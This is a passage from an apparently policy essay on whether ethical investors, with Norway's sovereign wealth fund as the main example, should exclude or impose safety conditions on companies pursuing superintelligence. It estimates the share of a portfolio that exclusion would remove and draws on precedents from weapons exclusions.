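| Zhipu | Aims for general intelligence | Not in 2025 | Unclear | Depends on newer models and tests |

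Alphabet is hard to classify because Google DeepMind mostly talks about artificial general intelligence, which is less advanced than superintelligence, although Fortune lists it among the laboratories actively pursuing superintelligence. Google said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. That automates some research, but hardly a substantial part of it. Honest investors could disagree about Alphabet, and excluding it would cost them more than excluding any other developer in the table.

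If the rule excluded six American companies but spared Zhipu, a Chinese company, because it trained its models more efficiently, the US government would probably object, as it did over Caterpillar. The draft therefore also covers models that independent tests rank alongside the largest ones. The investor would then have to commission such tests for Chinese models too, and exclude Zhipu if it met the other conditions.

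### How much of a portfolio would go

The Norwegian fund is a reasonable stand-in for a world equity portfolio because it owns shares in thousands of companies worldwide. Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Broadcom together made up 16% of its shares in November 2025, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*. Dividing the 16% in proportion to the companies' market values at the time gives roughly 3.5% for Nvidia, 2.8% for Microsoft, 2.5% for Alphabet, 2% for Amazon and 1.2% each for Meta and Broadcom.

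Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have listed since then. Indexes usually count only the shares available to the public, and most of the two companies' shares are not yet available. The last column therefore shows the most each version could remove if indexes counted every share, based on the companies' values when they listed.

| Version | Companies removed | Share of the portfolio | Upper limit |
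|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: specialist developers | Anthropic, and possibly Zhipu | About 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Middle: the draft with the 20% clause | Also Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX | About 6.5% | 9.4% |
| Broad: large part-owners and suppliers too | Also Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom | About 13% | 16% |

These estimates use figures that are now a year old, and the fund holds relatively more European shares than a world index does. By October 2026 its ten largest holdings made up more than 20% of its shares, so the broad version might remove more today.

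Under the earlier share-price assumptions, the broad version of the rule would cost an investor about 0.1% of the portfolio a year in lost diversification, four times as much as the middle version. That seems affordable for a church or university with strong convictions. But Norway's government also wants its fund to remain a broad global index fund.

The narrow version would cost an investor little, but it would leave them with stakes in much of the race to superintelligence through Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The middle version is the most defensible of the three because it excludes the companies trying to build superintelligence and avoids a long argument about who else uses Nvidia's chips.

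### Naming a technology before a treaty does

In 2020 the Norwegian committee proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without meaningful human control, to the list of banned weapons. No treaty prohibited them, and as far as the committee knew, nobody had used them. PAX, the Dutch peace organization, had asked for this addition and also wanted the fund to adopt "meaningful human control" as a general test for weapons.

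The committee thought it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even one that had learned to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because nobody could then be properly held accountable for the decision. Campaigners could similarly argue that a company shouldn't build a system able to take decisions away from people, even if the system might turn out to be benevolent.

The government declined to add autonomous weapons to the fund's exclusion criteria. It agreed that they were fundamentally problematic, but said they had no clear definition and were not yet in use, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021). It promised to keep studying the question, but the interim guidelines still don't list these weapons. Both objections would apply even more clearly to superintelligence.

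Waiting for clear evidence has not settled the matter either, because the technology came into use before people had agreed on what to call it. In their letter, the Christian groups ask the fund to add AI-controlled autonomous weapons to its exclusions because of Israel's use of Lavender, a system that identified targets in Gaza. But Lavender recommends targets to officers and does not attack on its own, so a manufacturer could accept the proposed ban and deny that it covers such a system.

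### Can a rule come before the norm?

Norges Bank wants exclusion criteria to reflect an "overlapping consensus", meaning ethical norms with broad public support. Without that support, an investor who excludes AI developers enforces only its own opinion. The Norwegian government used this argument in 2021 when it declined to exclude gambling companies, brewers and arms makers in general. According to Manifest's *Norway’s oil fund needs to “catch up” with ethical norms*, the committee's chair, Ola Mestad, also described its proposals as reflecting changes in norms and catching up with new issues, implying that investors act after norms change.

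Investors have sometimes excluded weapons makers before a treaty banned the weapons. The oil fund excluded several cluster munition makers in 2005, three years before the convention against their weapons, and it excluded nuclear weapons makers more than a decade before the 2017 treaty. Its rules have also influenced other investors. KLP relies on the Norwegian Council on Ethics' interpretation of "key component", and *Norway's Ethical Recommendations*, from the Don't Bank on the Bomb campaign, claims that other investors have followed the council's changes on weapons. Campaigners have an interest in believing this, but a published rule clearly can give other investors a definition to copy.

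The reply is only partly convincing for superintelligence. Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons had already killed people and were easy to recognize. An early rule could help by making people argue over a specific definition, but superintelligence would still have no victims, and scientists would still disagree about the danger.

A small investor is better placed than a national fund to adopt an exclusion rule first. The oil fund needs support from voters who disagree on many issues, whereas a church or a trade union needs it mainly from its own members. Kemp and colleagues also expect churches and universities to be more receptive to arguments about duty. If several small investors adopted the same wording, a larger fund could see how it worked before copying it.

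### Making investment conditional on safety

For technologies that can do both good and harm, Kemp and colleagues recommend that investors work with risky companies before considering exclusion. Investors would put these companies on a watchlist, agree on guidelines with them, and escalate only against those that refuse or break the guidelines. Kemp and colleagues mention that Legal & General's investment arm warned companies two years before it intended to divest, which gave them time to change.

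Applied to superintelligence, a conditional rule might read:

> The fund may buy new shares or bonds from a frontier developer only if the developer has agreed to independent tests before each larger training run, and to stop if it cannot show that it can control the model.

The condition applies to new shares and bonds because investors have the most influence when a company is raising money. OpenAI, which was looking for up to $20 billion in December 2026, might accept the condition from a fund offering much of that sum. Alphabet could ignore it and pay for DeepMind out of its profits.

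Norges Bank points out that when it excludes a company and sells its shares, it loses contact with the company and any direct influence over it. But engagement has limited value at companies whose founders can outvote all other shareholders, and companies can withdraw safety promises, as Google did when it removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

A conditional rule also works against stigma, because a developer that passed the tests could advertise its investors' approval and keep working towards superintelligence. That is acceptable to someone who objects only to recklessness, as Stuart Russell seems to. Anyone who thinks that no company should attempt the work at all should choose exclusion instead.

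The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which companies developing artificial general intelligence would be widely open to international investors and operate under government regulation. An exclusion rule would work against this model. If cautious investors all refused to take part, ownership would pass to investors who worried less. This objection to exclusion is weaker where the founders hold most of the votes.

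A conditional rule could also address the race between developers by asking each one to promise to stop training larger models once its main rivals make the same promise. The promise would not restrict a developer until those rivals agreed, so an executive who says the company keeps going only because of competition would find it awkward to refuse. Lawyers would have to check that the promise didn't break competition law.
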